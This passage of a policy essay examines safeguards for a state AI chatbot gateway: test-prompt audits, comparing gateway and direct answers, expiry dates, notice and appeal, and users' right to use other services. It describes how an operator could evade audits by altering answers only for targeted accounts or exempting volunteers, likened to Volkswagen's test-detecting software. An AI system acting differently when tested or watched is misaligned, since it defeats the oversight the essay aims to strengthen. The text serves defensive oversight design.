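Random testing works poorly for rare subjects. If only 1 prompt in 10 million concerns rent strikes, then by the same shortcut auditors would need about 30 million random prompts to find a rule against the subject. They would do better to guess the subject and write questions about it. If the gateway refused a tenth of questions about rent strikes, asking 29 such questions would give the same 95% chance of catching the rule. Tenants' unions, journalists and doctors would be good at suggesting subjects, because they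 know what a government might want to suppress in their fields.

Auditors can detect silent rewriting by asking the model the same questions through the gateway and directly through the provider, then comparing the answers. Because a model's wording varies, auditors need many answers to each question. If the model mentions tenants' unions in 60% of its direct answers but only 30% of those that come through the gateway, about 40 answers from each route would usually be enough to detect the difference. The method requires the provider to offer the same version of the model outside the gateway, and auditors to know the gateway's settings. South Korea's service would be a good place to try it, because auditors could also compare the answers from its three operators.

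Testing is unlikely to detect altered answers when the operator targets a small group. Suppose the gateway alters answers only for 1,000 journalists and activists in a country of 50 million. That is 1 account in 50,000, so auditors would need about 150,000 randomly chosen accounts to have a 95% chance of including at least one target, and that person would still have to ask about an affected subject. An audit of 200 volunteers would have a 0.4% chance of including a target, and the operator could eliminate that chance by exempting the volunteers.

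Volkswagen cheated official emissions tests in this way. It sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised test conditions and reduced pollution only then. Researchers exposed the cheating by measuring emissions on ordinary roads.

Auditors could copy that approach by recruiting likely targets, such as opposition politicians and reporters, and comparing the answers they get with those other people get. Hiding users' identities from the operator, as anonymous tokens do, would protect them better because the operator couldn't single out their accounts. Attestation and a public record of the software would also expose a rule that named accounts, provided that the record included the list of names.

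### Expiry dates

Lawmakers often attach an expiry date to a surveillance power so that it ends unless they vote to keep it, but collection may continue after that date, as it did under Section 702. In 2024 Congress extended the law for two years, to 20 April 2026. The deadline was later moved to 30 April and then to June, and the law lapsed on 12 June. Agencies kept collecting because the law allows it until the court's yearly approval runs out, as *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains. Companies that refuse to comply risk fines of $250,000 a day, according to Michigan Public (2026).

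The expiry date forced a debate in 2024, when Congress renewed the powers with 56 changes, and the government needs Congress's agreement again before March 2027. But supporters can choose a convenient time to seek renewal. Jim Himes and Mark Warner, two senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, have been pushing for it before the new Congress takes office in January, over the objections of privacy advocates (Sledge 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Congress may include the extension in the annual defence bill, which few legislators want to reject.

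A gateway's expiry date should apply to logging and filtering but not to the service itself. A parliament would hesitate to shut down a service that millions of people used to claim benefits, so a deadline for the whole gateway would leave legislators almost no choice but to renew it. If the logging power expired separately, people could keep using the gateway without the operator recording their conversations. The law would also need to end collection and delete old logs on the day of expiry, even under existing orders, and require a separate vote for renewal.

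### Notice and appeal

Users can't challenge a decision they don't know about. In 2013 Australia's financial regulator asked internet providers to block the address of a fraudulent site. The block also cut off about 1,200 unrelated sites that shared the address, including Melbourne Free University's. Visitors saw no explanation, and the cause took weeks to emerge.

A gateway could attach a short notice to every refusal, with the number of the rule and a link for appeals. It could do the same when it switches models, as Anthropic does for Fable 5, or changes an answer. Notice would show an attacker which attempts a filter caught, but a refusal already reveals that. Secrecy is easier to justify for flags that an official is investigating, and the operator could delay notice of those until the investigation ends.

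The European Court accepted that a remedy can work without notifying people that their communications were intercepted, if anyone who suspects interception can complain to an independent body that gives reasoned, binding decisions. It thought notice would often be useless in bulk interception, partly because the agencies may not know where a foreign target is. But a gateway's operator knows who the user is and can already message her, so the reason for dispensing with notice largely does not apply.

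The appeals process has to keep up with the filter's mistakes. The filter in the earlier example wrongly flagged about 80,000 prompts a day. If users appealed 1 in 100 of them and each appeal took 15 minutes, the work would occupy 25 full-time staff, which is affordable. The more serious problem is that most people won't appeal, particularly if they asked about something embarrassing, and a successful appeal helps only the person who made it. The appeals body should therefore be able to suspend a rule for everyone once appeals have overturned a set share of that rule's decisions.

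An appeal can also attract unwanted attention. A tenant who wants to know why the gateway refused her question about rent strikes would have to tell an official that she asked it. She would risk less if a separate body handled appeals and the operator could not see who made them.

### A right to use other services

The simplest safeguard for users is being able to stop using the gateway. A law could bar the state from blocking or slowing other AI services without a court order against the particular service. It could also require every public office to offer an alternative to the gateway, such as a paper form or a telephone line, since people can't stop using the gateway if it is the only way to claim a benefit they need.

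A legal right to use other chatbots is easier to check than a promise about logs, because anyone can see whether another chatbot opens. But it offers weaker protection against legislators. EU rules have barred internet providers from blocking or slowing specific services since 2016, except where other laws require a block. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik within days, and providers had to block them. Many people supported the ban, and the EU's General Court upheld it. It still shows that a later law can override a right set out in ordinary legislation, so a country that wants durable protection would have to put the right in its constitution.

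### Which safeguards help against which misuse

The table rates each safeguard against the four routes to misuse: new purposes, officials who target opponents, insiders and intruders, and suppliers. The ratings are rough and assume that courts can rule against the government.

| Safeguard | New purposes | Officials against opponents | Insiders and intruders | Suppliers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
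| Independent approval of access | Some | Strong | Little | Little | Judges depend on what agencies tell them |
| Recorded searches, reviewed later | Little | Some | Strong | Some | Findings can come years late or stay secret |
| Standing oversight board | Some | Some | Some | Some | A government can empty or fill the seats |
| Published blocking rules | Strong | Some | Little | Some | Secret exceptions can multiply |
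| Test prompts | Some | Little | Some | Strong | Misses rules aimed at a few people |
| Expiry dates | Some | Little | Little | Little | Old orders can outlast the law |
| Notice and appeal | Some | Some | Little | Some | Few users appeal, and some notices stay secret |
| Right to use other services | Some | Strong | Some | Some | A later law can remove it |
| Attestation and public software records | Some | Some | Strong | Strong | The government may hold the machines |
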